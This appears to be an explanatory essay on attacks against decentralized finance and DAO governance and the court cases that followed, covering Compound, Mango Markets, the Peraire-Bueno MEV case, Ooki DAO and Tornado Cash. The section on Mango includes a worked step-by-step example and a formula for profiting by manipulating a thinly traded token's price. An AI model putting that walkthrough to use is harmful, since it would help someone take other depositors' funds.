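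According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker bought some of the DAO's governance tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already accepted. The new proposal included a command that could delete the proposal's own code. After the members accepted it, the attacker used the command, replaced the deleted code with different code, and withdrew governance tokens from the DAO.

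The trick worked because the members had in effect approved a location on the blockchain, and the DAO would run whatever code it later found there. It was as if a company's board had approved "the contract in the top drawer" and left the drawer unlocked. Higher turnout would not have prevented this, since the members who voted were content with what they thought they were approving. To catch the trick, a member would have had to read the code of a proposal that looked familiar, notice the deletion command, and understand why anyone would want to delete the code.

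Beanstalk's attacker had relied on the same gap between description and code. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes how the attacker hid the real function of the request for Ukraine behind a technique that lets programmers swap parts of a contract. Voters can also be misled by accident. In 2021, a bug in Tally, a popular website for DAO voting, turned votes against a proposal into votes for it. The bug lasted more than three months because few users could read the transactions they were signing.

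The serious weaknesses that audits uncovered were almost all in the code, but only nine of the 28 DAO incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected involved a code flaw. Fourteen involved getting hold of tokens, nine involved misleading voters or exploiting the websites they used, and four involved bribery; some incidents fell into more than one category. A DAO could therefore pass an audit and remain open to the kinds of attack that made up most of these incidents.

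### Compound: outvoting the people who turned up

Compound is a large lending program whose governance token is COMP. In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy won a vote to move about $24 million of Compound's treasury into a vault Humpy controlled. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reports that Humpy had built up the necessary COMP across several wallets.

Compound's low turnout made this feasible. In the data from March 2024, an average of 5.1 percent of all COMP took part in a vote. With 10 million COMP in existence, someone holding about 512,000 could match the average turnout alone. Humpy had earlier accumulated votes at Balancer, a trading program, and used them to help direct token rewards to a pool from which Humpy profited, until other holders voted to cut off the rewards.

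This is harder to call an attack than the other two. The proposal did what its text said, and the other holders could have voted it down. Anyone who believes that a program's result is the rightful one has no reason to complain. The objection is that one voter was awarding himself money that belonged to all the holders, and that people who ignore a vote have not agreed to that. I expect most investors in an ordinary fund would find this objection obvious, but Compound had no guardian who could cancel a proposal for that reason.

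Within days Humpy gave up the grant in return for a plan to pay part of Compound's reserves to holders who locked up their tokens. A similar bargain had ended a smaller attack in November 2023 on Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project. The attacker had bought enough votes to take what remained of the treasury. The members' only defense was a proposal they had made earlier, which would have put the money permanently out of everyone's reach. After the two sides exchanged messages written into Ethereum transactions, the attacker accepted about $10,000 to drop the attack.

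### How many vote, and who decides

Low turnout and concentrated votes are normal in DAOs. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examined 48 votes at Uniswap, a large exchange run by smart contracts. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the 7,864 organizations listed on Tally to 54 by removing tests, duplicates and projects without usable market data.

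| Study | Sample | Participation | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feichtinger and colleagues | 26 DAOs, March 2024 | On average, 5% of all tokens voted | In 3 DAOs, one delegate held most of the delegated votes |
| *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* | 48 Uniswap votes | Not measured here | On average, the largest voter cast 46% of votes and the top two cast 65% |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 DAOs, September 2025 | On average, 21% of outstanding tokens were registered, in the 36 DAOs that require it | In 39 DAOs, the top ten held more than half of the voting power |
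| Madhwal and colleagues | 54 DAOs, October 2026 | In the median DAO, votes equal to 4.3% of all tokens | In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 42% of delegated votes and the top ten held 98% |

These studies measure different things, so the table cannot show whether DAOs are becoming more or less concentrated. At Uniswap, concentration fell slowly over the period studied. A delegate with 42 percent of the votes may represent thousands of people who chose her, but one person can also control several addresses, in which case the figures understate concentration.

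Quorums offer less protection than they seem to. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with the largest delegates' votes, a single delegate could meet the quorum alone, though others could still outvote that delegate. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the votes that holders had delegated, so nothing could pass until more people took part.

Turnout is low partly because of apathy and partly because some owners keep their tokens where they generally cannot vote with them. Pahari and colleagues found that, on average, accounts at centralized exchanges held more than 10 percent of outstanding tokens, and trading and lending programs held another 3.5 percent. An exchange could vote in its customers' place, but users dislike that even more. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered its customers' Uniswap tokens in 2022, the protests were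 so strong that it withdrew and called the registration a mistake.

### Remedies and their side effects

A delay between acquiring tokens and voting with them defeats the kind of flash loan attack used on Beanstalk. It does little against someone like Humpy, who can afford to hold tokens for months. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes a stronger version that gives tokens more weight the longer a voter has held them. A timelock after the vote helps only if somebody reads the code during the wait and can cancel the proposal. Delays also slow repairs. In September 2021, an upgrade that Compound's voters had approved began paying out tokens by mistake, and the fix had to go through the same voting process.

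Delegates can give proposals the attention that most holders do not. But delegation often concentrates power further, as both Pahari and colleagues and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) argue. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. Delegates also vote with tokens they do not own, so a delegate who takes a bribe may lose her reputation but does not bear most of the fall in the token's price.

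Some DAOs give a guardian or security council the power to veto proposals or pause the system. This could have stopped all three proposals if the people in charge had recognized the danger. Aave, another lending program, paused some of its markets this way in November 2023 after learning of a vulnerability, then left the recovery to its ordinary votes. But a guardian could also block proposals it merely dislikes. Madhwal and colleagues suggest judging such powers by their scope and duration, and by whether token holders can review them or replace the people who use them.

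Vote locking requires members to deposit their tokens for a fixed period, up to four years in some DAOs, so that anyone who wrecks the organization also loses money. Pahari and colleagues report that no DAO in their sample that uses vote locking has suffered an attack by someone buying up votes. That depends on what counts as an attack, since Humpy's campaign at Balancer used locked tokens. Locking also created a new kind of middleman. Many holders want the rewards for locking without giving up the right to sell, so they hand their tokens to a service that locks them, collects the votes and issues a tradable substitute. One such service, Convex, holds 53 percent of the votes at Curve, a large exchange for stablecoins, and another, Aura, holds 65 percent at Balancer.

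### The comparison with shareholders

Balietti and colleagues cite average voting participation of about 6.3 percent in DAOs, compared with 70 to 80 percent in traditional corporations. Defenders of DAOs reply that shareholders also vote little, and nobody concludes that companies are a failed experiment. Many small investors do vote little, but large funds vote regularly.

More importantly, a shareholder vote usually decides much less than a token vote. Shareholders elect directors and approve a few major decisions, while the board decides how to spend the company's money. In an American company, a shareholder resolution to send $24 million to one investor's vault would normally be only advisory. Directors who followed it would still owe the company a duty of loyalty, and other shareholders could sue them for breaching it. If a controlling shareholder had arranged the deal, a court could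 review whether its terms were fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders had properly approved it. An investor who buys more than 5 percent of a listed company also has to disclose her stake and her intentions, so she could not quietly collect votes across several wallets.

DAOs do have some advantages over companies. Anyone can inspect their votes and treasuries, which let researchers measure all this. Some DAOs also kept The DAO's right to split, which a large group used at Nouns, a DAO built around digital art. This right protects members who notice a harmful proposal in time to leave, but not those who learn of it after it has run.

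A DAO can also register as a legal entity, called a legal wrapper, in places such as Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands. A wrapper lets the organization sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it can shield members from personal liability for its debts. The rest of company law does not automatically apply. Under Wyoming's statute, members owe one another no fiduciary duties beyond good faith and fair dealing unless the organization's own documents impose them. A large token holder in a registered DAO could therefore still be free to vote for her own grant, though the other members would have a clearer way to sue.

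## Mango Markets, 2022: is an exploit that the code allows a crime?

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending program on the Solana blockchain. He pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed against the paper profit, and the program allowed every step. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but the judge threw out all three convictions in May 2025. In November 2026 another judge of the same court acquitted two brothers whom prosecutors had accused of stealing about $25 million from traders on Ethereum. Neither judge held that code is law. They found instead that prosecutors had tried part of Eisenberg's case in the wrong place and had not proved a material misrepresentation in either case.

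### Borrowing against a price he had pushed up

Mango's customers could deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other customers' deposits. They could also trade perpetual futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the price of a token and never expire. If the price rises from $1 to $10, the buyer of a contract on one token gains $9 and the seller loses $9. Mango's program counted such a gain as collateral before the buyer cashed it in. Eisenberg chose contracts on Mango's own governance token, MNGO, which few people traded.

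Suppose the token costs $1 and the program lends up to half of what an account is worth. The trade then goes like this:

1. The trader opens two accounts and puts $50,000 in each. The first account sells the second a contract on 100,000 tokens. Whatever one gains the other loses, so he has not really bet on anything.
2. He spends $40,000 buying the token itself on the outside exchanges from which the program takes its price. Few tokens are for sale, and the price climbs to $10.
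3. The second account now shows a gain of $900,000 and is worth $950,000 on paper. He borrows $475,000 of other people's deposits and withdraws it.
4. He stops buying and the price falls back to $1. The gain disappears, leaving a debt of $475,000 with only $50,000 behind it.

He then abandons both accounts. Even if the tokens he bought are worthless, he is $335,000 ahead, and the other customers are $375,000 short. In general, with a deposit $d$ in each account, a contract on $n$ tokens, a price that goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a lending limit $f$ and a cost $c$ of moving the price,

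$$\text{profit} = f\,[\,d + n(p_1 - p_0)\,] - 2d - c$$

The cost $c$ depends on how many tokens outsiders are selling, but the contract size $n$ does not, because the same person is on both sides of the contract and needs nobody else's agreement. If he doubles the contract to 200,000 tokens, the profit rises to $785,000 and the cost of moving the price stays the same. Limiting contracts in proportion to the token's ordinary trading volume would have made the trade much less attractive.

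Eisenberg's version was about a hundred times larger, with roughly $5 million in each account. The price of MNGO rose more than tenfold in under an hour.

### A settlement by token vote

Before the public knew who he was, Eisenberg offered Mango's DAO a deal. He would return some of the tokens, the DAO's treasury would cover the remaining losses, and the members would give up their claims and not pursue a criminal investigation. He voted for his own proposal with more than 30 million MNGO he had taken from the program. The proposal failed, but within days the members approved a second version by a wide margin. Under the approved deal, he returned about $67 million and kept the rest as a "bug bounty", the usual term for a reward for reporting a flaw.

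Members had reason to accept, since they might otherwise have got nothing back, so the vote is poor evidence that they thought he deserved the money. Soon afterwards Eisenberg identified himself and defended what he had done as a "successful and legal trading strategy" (quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

In early 2023 Mango Labs, a company behind the project, sued Eisenberg for $47 million. His lawyers answered that the matter was settled and that the company had never explained how it reached that figure. Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* identifies the legal question as whether a settlement that a DAO approves by vote binds anyone. Eisenberg had earlier relied on what the code permitted, but he now relied on an agreement between people. Mango Labs, whose project governed itself by token vote, was asking a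 court to disregard the result of such a vote.

The vote could not bind prosecutors in any case. Federal agents had arrested Eisenberg in Puerto Rico in December 2022.

### The conviction and how it came undone

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called the prosecution the Justice Department's first cryptocurrency open-market manipulation case. Open-market manipulation means moving a price through real trades, without spreading false rumors or forging documents. After a ten-day trial, the jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

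Manipulation cases are hard to win in any market, because every large purchase moves the price and a trader may have an innocent reason for making it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how prosecutors try to overcome this by arguing that the trading itself implied a false statement. It presents Eisenberg's case as one of three recent decisions that show the difficulty of that approach.

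Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the two commodities convictions because of venue, the rule that a criminal trial must take place in a district where part of the crime did. Eisenberg's lawyers had argued that no relevant act happened in the Southern District of New York, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two connections prosecutors offered. A contractor for AscendEX, an exchange Eisenberg had used to move the price, had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO during the episode. The judge found that neither connection put an essential part of the offenses in the district.

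The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that the government may retry a defendant whose first trial was held in the wrong venue. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department had to decide whether to retry the Mango Markets case.

Subramanian went further on wire fraud and acquitted Eisenberg. Wire fraud means using electronic communications to obtain money through a material deception, one capable of affecting the recipient's decision. Prosecutors argued first that Eisenberg implied he would repay when he used the program's "borrow" function. The judge found no evidence that the function carried any obligation to repay. Mango had no terms of service, and he wrote that its designers could equally have labeled the function "access collateral".

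This fits how such programs work, though it sounds pedantic. A bank that lends without security relies on the customer's promise to repay, whereas Mango's program relied on collateral it could seize if the loan went bad, so a customer could walk away from a loan without deceiving anyone.

Prosecutors also argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg represented his collateral as valuable. The judge answered that the platform had measured the value automatically, so Eisenberg had said nothing untrue about it. This is the weaker half of the ruling, because Eisenberg had just created that price so that the program would measure it. Still, a law against manipulation addresses that problem more directly than a law against lying, and the judge threw out the manipulation conviction only because the case was tried in the wrong district. Only the jury has decided whether he manipulated the market, and it found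 that he did.

### The appeal

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, and the case was still open in early 2026. In a 22 December 2025 brief described by DL News, they argued that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also said the judge had ignored evidence from Mango's user guide, which told borrowers that they must pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio", a measure of an account's assets against its debts, above zero until they repaid. They added that fraud does not require a written contract, and that courts regularly uphold convictions of people who lied to investors without signing anything.

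The user guide is their best evidence because it weakens the claim that the platform gave users only a word on a button. But a defender could say the same passage only describes when the program would seize the collateral, and it is doubtful that a guide customers need not read or accept amounts to a promise.

The brief also argued that blockchains deserve no special treatment. It compared Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could change or pause the platform, as they did after the theft. The comparison is partly sound, since a fraudster should not escape liability merely because a computer approved the application. But a bank usually has the applicant fill in and sign a form, which gives the court a statement whose truth it can test, and Mango had no such form.

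Eisenberg remained in prison throughout because he was serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material. Investigators had found the material when they arrested him, and he had pleaded guilty.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the empty fields

The second case involved the order of transactions on Ethereum. In 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, which are computers whose owners have deposited ether. Validators take turns adding blocks of transactions, one every 12 seconds. Whoever chooses the order within a block can profit from it, and traders call that profit maximal extractable value, or MEV.

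One way to earn it is a sandwich. Suppose a token costs $1 and a customer places an order to buy it at any price up to $1.10. A bot that sees the waiting order buys first, which drives up the price. The customer's purchase then goes through at close to $1.10, more than she needed to pay, and the bot immediately sells what it bought at a profit. The plan is safe for the bot only if the three trades stay together in that order.

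Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialized firms assemble the blocks. A go-between called a relay sends the validator only the block's header, a summary that does not reveal the trades. Signing the header commits the validator to the block, and the relay then releases the contents.

In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way around this. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the steps from the court's opinion. The brothers placed eight orders as bait, and sandwich bots built trades around them. When the brothers' validator received the block's header, it returned a signed version with two important fields set to zero. A relay called Ultrasound did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The network would reject a block with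 such a header, so the brothers had time to publish a different block that replaced their bait purchases with sales that benefited them.

The bots had already bought and could no longer sell at a profit. In one example from the trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25. It made such a bad purchase only because it was programmed to resell the tokens a moment later.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder the proceeds. Unchained reported that prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch" in which the brothers posed as legitimate validators, while the defense compared it to "stealing a base in baseball". Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency, filed a brief against what it called the "honest validator" theory of fraud. In Ethereum's technical documents, an honest validator is one that follows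 the protocol's rules. The prosecutors' theory was that the brothers implicitly promised to be honest by taking part. That is a lot to infer from a signature a computer produces automatically, especially when the other side was also trying to profit from someone else's order.

The lawyers also argued over what the jury should hear about intent. The defense stressed that the brothers believed they were acting within Ethereum's technical framework. Judge Jessica Clarke replied that "there is no requirement that the defendants knew their actions were illegal", as quoted by BeInCrypto, so a sincere belief in "code is law" would not have been enough to protect them.

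After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jurors could not agree, and Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as soon as February. But on 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of every charge, ruling that even the evidence most favorable to the government could not support a conviction.

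She reasoned that the falsehood in the empty fields could not be material because the relay never read them, so it "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She acknowledged that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost, and described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* also reports her observation that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

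The false zeros in the header could not have deceived any relay, because a careful relay would have rejected them and a careless one would not have read them. The bots' owners lost the money, and they never saw the header. Prosecutors therefore needed the broader theory about honest validators, but that theory had little support without a rule that validators had agreed to.

Clarke's acquittal of the brothers is also harder to undo than Subramanian's acquittal of Eisenberg. If an appeals court disagrees with Subramanian, it can restore the jury's guilty verdict. The brothers' jury reached no verdict, so a reversal would mean a second trial. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the Constitution's ban on trying someone twice for the same crime prevents an appeal in that situation.

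### How much of the defense the courts accepted

Both judges accepted that a program can pay out money without anyone having deceived it, but not that this made the payout rightful or put the matter beyond a court's reach. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not charged.

False data can also change what a program does. In December 2023 Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, pleaded guilty to computer fraud after feeding fake price data to a smart contract, which then paid him about $9 million in unearned fees. That contract acted on the false data, whereas the Ultrasound relay ignored the false fields and Mango's program read a price at which people had actually traded. Ahmed's plea meant that no jury weighed a "code is law" defense, but his conduct looks much more like ordinary fraud than the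 conduct in the other two cases.

Written terms could have changed Eisenberg's trial. If Mango had required each borrower to promise to repay the loan, failing to repay would have been a breach of contract, which is not by itself a crime. But making that promise without ever meaning to keep it would have been fraud. Eisenberg called his withdrawal of $110 million a successful trading strategy, which would have been strong evidence that he never meant to repay. As it was, there was no promise for his statements to contradict, so they did him little harm on the wire fraud charge.

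The wording of the terms would matter as much as having them. The DAO's terms gave precedence to its code, which helped the thief more than the investors. A rule for validators would also need to bind whoever breaks it. Before sending validators headers, a relay could require them to promise not to use a block's contents to replace the block.

In a brief that Clarke admitted in January 2026, the DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, argued that due process requires the government to set new rules for novel technologies through lawmaking, not prosecutions (Inner City Press, 2026). People should be able to find out what is criminal before they do it, and it is hard to name a rule that prohibited a validator from reordering a block. The argument is less convincing for Eisenberg, since price manipulation was an offense long before smart contracts existed. Accepting it also means giving up much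 of "code is law", because legislators would write the rules that the code was supposed to make unnecessary.

Until they do, platforms can easily write their own terms. But agreeing to terms means making a promise to somebody, and many of these projects insist that nobody runs them.

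## Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash: who answers for software that nobody claims to run

In August 2021 the founders of bZx, a program for trading with borrowed money, handed it over to a DAO. One of them told users that regulators would then be unable to make it comply. Two years later a federal court in California fined the DAO, by then renamed Ooki, $643,542. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the American government could not impose sanctions on the core programs of Tornado Cash, the Ethereum mixing service, because nobody could own them. But in 2025 a jury in New York convicted one of the service's developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

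### "Given it all to the community"

bZx let customers bet on the price of one token against another. A customer who put down $1,000 and took a position five times that size gained $500 if the price rose 10 percent, and lost the whole deposit if it fell 20 percent. A company called bZeroX ran the website, collected fees and held the administrator keys, passwords that let it change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds.

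American law generally requires anyone who offers such bets to ordinary customers to use an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts. A firm that takes customers' deposits for these bets must also register and check its customers' identities. bZeroX did none of this. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) quotes a call in which a founder said moving to a DAO would make bZx "future-proof". When regulators asked it to comply, he said, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". A 2023 ruling in a separate lawsuit names the speaker as Kyle Kistner.

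After the handover, the software worked as before, and the fees went to the DAO's treasury. The DAO also received the administrator keys, so its voters could still pause trading or change the code, and could have used those powers to comply.

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced a $250,000 settlement with bZeroX, Kistner and his co-founder Tom Bean, and sued Ooki DAO. It argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. Futures law applies to any "person", which includes associations. The agency said the members were the token holders who had voted.

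Mersinger (2022), one of the agency's own commissioners, objected to that definition in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*. She imagined two token holders, one of whom votes on some unrelated matter. Under the definition, only the one who votes becomes a member and may be personally liable for whatever the DAO does wrong. Token holders would therefore avoid voting, even for a proposal to obey the law. That would be a serious problem for organizations where about 5 percent of tokens are used to vote.

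Mersinger also disliked that the settlement held the founders liable simply as members of the DAO. The agency had borrowed this rule from state-law disputes between private parties, including one over a broken leg. She would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which requires knowing about the wrongdoing and intentionally assisting it. That charge would have covered Bean and Kistner but not someone who had voted once on an unrelated matter. However, the agency can only bring it if it can find the people responsible, and the next DAO's founders might be anonymous.

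### Papers in a chat box

A lawsuit cannot begin until the plaintiff delivers the papers to the defendant. The CFTC complained in a motion, quoted in Techdirt's *How Do You Sue A DAO?*, that Ooki DAO had no office, mailing address, officers or agent. The CFTC's lawyers had therefore put the papers into the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. William Orrick (2022), the federal judge in the case, accepted this method of delivery on 3 October.

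Four industry groups and investors asked the judge to reconsider. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the CFTC had not shown that a chat box or a forum would notify the voters it had described as members. Baker McKenzie (2022) reported that the judge made the agency serve two of the token holders as well, after learning that it knew who they were.

His full ruling came in December. As Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) explains, he reasoned that the agency was suing the DAO and not each voter, so notifying some of them was enough, and the DAO plainly knew about the case. He also rejected the argument that suing a DAO was like suing the internet, because the token holders controlled the administrator keys and could be liable for using them just as bZeroX could. He limited this conclusion to "this specific case", and a DAO whose voters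 had no such keys would have a better argument.

Nobody came to court to defend Ooki. One reason, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, was that anyone who appeared for the DAO could have been identified as one of its liable members. Staying silent made sense for each member, but it meant that the DAO lost by default when Orrick entered judgment in June 2023. The penalty was the legal maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations.

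Because Ooki DAO defaulted, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) took the CFTC's allegations as true, and no defendant contested them. The order is therefore weak precedent, but it is more useful as an example of how a court can enforce a judgment against a DAO. It banned Ooki from trading and required it to take down its website. McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, noted that the order also covered the companies that provided the site's hosting and domain name. Nobody could order Ethereum to delete the contracts, and the judge acknowledged that closing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

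### Partners who never agreed to be partners

Customers of bZx had a different complaint, about a theft. On 5 November 2021, they said, one of its developers opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. Malicious software in the document gave a hacker the developer's keys, and the hacker took about $55 million from bZx's contracts on two blockchains. The DAO voted to compensate the victims partly with "debt tokens", which it would buy back gradually, but the victims calculated that full repayment would take thousands of years.

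Nineteen of them, who had together lost $1.7 million, sued the founders, their companies and two investors for negligence, arguing that everyone who held bZx's governance tokens was a partner. In American law, people who run a business together for profit generally form a partnership, even if they never meant to, unless they have registered some other kind of entity. Each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. A partner with a 1 percent interest could therefore face a judgment for the whole $55 million and have to pursue the other partners for their portions, while a shareholder with 1 percent of an ordinary company risks only what she paid for her stock.

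In March 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, the US District Court for the Southern District of California allowed the case to continue against Kistner and the two investors but dismissed the claims against Bean and the companies for the time being. The defendants had argued that customers kept custody of their own assets. The judge answered that this meant nothing if a hacker could take everything through one developer's keys. He also noted that hackers had robbed bZx three times in 2020, so another theft was foreseeable.

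In *Sarcuni*, the court found only that a partnership among the participants was "plausibly alleged", as JD Supra accurately reports. At that stage of the case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. The CLS Blue Sky Blog overstates the ruling by describing it as a holding that the participants had created a partnership.

The same question came up over Lido, a service that pools customers' ether and uses it to run Ethereum validators. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's governance tokens on an exchange and lost money. He sued Lido's DAO and four investment firms as its partners, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that he did not claim to have bought his tokens from any of them. The Defiant reports that Lido had more than 70 staff, so it does not fit well with the idea of an organization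 that nobody ran.

In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the case proceed against the DAO and three of the firms. He wrote that the complaint plausibly claimed that Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz "jointly carried on the DAO's business for profit", because they had allegedly taken part in governance. He dismissed the fourth firm, Robot Ventures. According to Winston & Strawn (2024), the complaint did not allege that Robot Ventures had taken part in governance or had said it would.

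A critic quoted by DL News warned that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable. Chhabria did not go that far, and it is easy to distinguish a large investment firm that negotiates with a project's founders from a customer who comments on a proposal. But he did not say where the line between them falls, and he made the same unfortunate distinction that Mersinger had criticized, which makes it safest for holders of governance tokens never to use them.

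### What a mixer does

Anyone can read the record of payments on Ethereum, so someone who connects an address with a person can see what that person owns and whom they pay. A mixer breaks the connection between the address that sends money and the one that receives it.

Tornado Cash did this with pools for fixed amounts. Suppose five people each deposit 100 ether in the same pool and get their own secret code. One of them later withdraws 100 ether to a new address by proving, with a cryptographic method, that she knows one of the five codes without revealing which. An observer has a one-in-five chance of guessing the depositor. With a thousand deposits, the chance is one in a thousand. The amounts have to be equal because an observer could match a lone deposit of 83.7 ether to a later withdrawal of 83.7.

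The new address needs ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, but sending it ether from the old address would link the two again. Third parties called relayers solved this by paying the fee in return for a cut of the withdrawal. If the network fee were 1 ether and the relayer's cut were 2, the user would receive 97 of her 100. (Real fees are far lower.) Part of the relayer's cut usually went to people who had locked up TORN, the governance token of Tornado Cash's DAO.

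The developers could initially change the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power. They kept the power to change other parts or passed it to the DAO.

| Part of Tornado Cash | What it did | Who could change it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and paid withdrawals | Nobody |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers and collected fees from them | The DAO's voters |
| Website | Let people use the pools without writing code | The developers, according to prosecutors |

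Most of the argument since 2022 has been about which row of this table matters. The attacker who took over the DAO in 2023, for instance, could steal its governance tokens but could not access the deposits in the pools.

### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury Department put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The main reason was that the Lazarus Group, a group of North Korean hackers, had used Tornado Cash to launder some of the almost $1 billion in cryptocurrency it had stolen. North Korea uses such money to pay for weapons.

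Six users sued the Treasury. One had donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. Another had started using it after someone linked his crypto transactions to his home address. The trial court rejected their free speech and due process claims, and on appeal they argued only that the Treasury had exceeded its authority under the sanctions law.

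That law, passed in 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Don Willett (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel of the Fifth Circuit appeals court that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. No one could keep anybody out of the pools, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money with the sanctions in force.

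The Treasury replied that its regulations counted "contracts" and "services" as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that a user of the pools had no one on the other side. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, as Szabo had done with smart contracts in 1996. Willett thought the comparison failed because the owner of a vending machine can restock it, change the price or unplug it. He also said the pools were tools rather than a service, since they involved no human effort.

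The ruling is narrow. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that the government could sanction, and he said that contracts with someone in control might be different. His reasoning would do little to protect Ooki's contracts, with their administrator keys. But the ruling rewards developers who give up control. If a team keeps an off switch in case of theft, the government has something to sanction, which it may not have if the team destroys the switch. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and said that only Congress could fix them.

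The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing the new legal and policy questions raised by sanctioning activity on a changing technology. It left one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on the list. It argued that the lawsuit no longer had a purpose, but the trial court disagreed. In April the court declared the original sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

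### The trial of Roman Storm

Prosecutors in Manhattan had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. They said Tornado Cash had handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. Semenov was still at large, so Storm stood trial alone in July 2025.

Storm's best defense was that the pools were permanent. He could not freeze a thief's deposit or refuse a withdrawal, and he had published the software for anyone to use. The prosecutors focused on everything around the pools. Storm and his partners had paid for the website, which most customers relied on, had designed the relayer system, and had profited from TORN. They could have checked customers on the website, and by 2022 they knew that North Korea was using it. The defense answered that the Lazarus Group could have gone directly to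 the pools. That is true, but it does not explain why the developers should have kept offering such customers a convenient route.

The parties also disagreed about what counts as transmitting money. Under 2019 Treasury guidance, someone who supplies anonymizing software is not a money transmitter, while someone who uses it to provide a service is. Storm argued that a transmitter must control the money. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected that reading in 2024 when she refused to dismiss the case.

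On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the other two, which carry up to twenty years each. At the end of September he asked Failla to acquit him, arguing that prosecutors had proved at most that he failed to stop criminals, not that he meant to help them. The same kind of request succeeded for Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers in the same courthouse. In March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges.

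The government was also becoming less willing to bring cases like Storm's. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. He added that if software is truly decentralized and no third party holds customers' assets, the department would not bring new charges like the one Storm had just been convicted of.

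A Dutch court was tougher on Alexey Pertsev, a third developer of Tornado Cash, and in May 2024 sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. It held him responsible for how he and his partners had designed the software, including the lack of any means to stop criminals from using it. He appealed. Willett treated the lack of control as a reason the pools were not property, while the Dutch court treated it as a choice the designers should answer for. These positions are compatible, because a person can be responsible for releasing something that no longer belongs to him.

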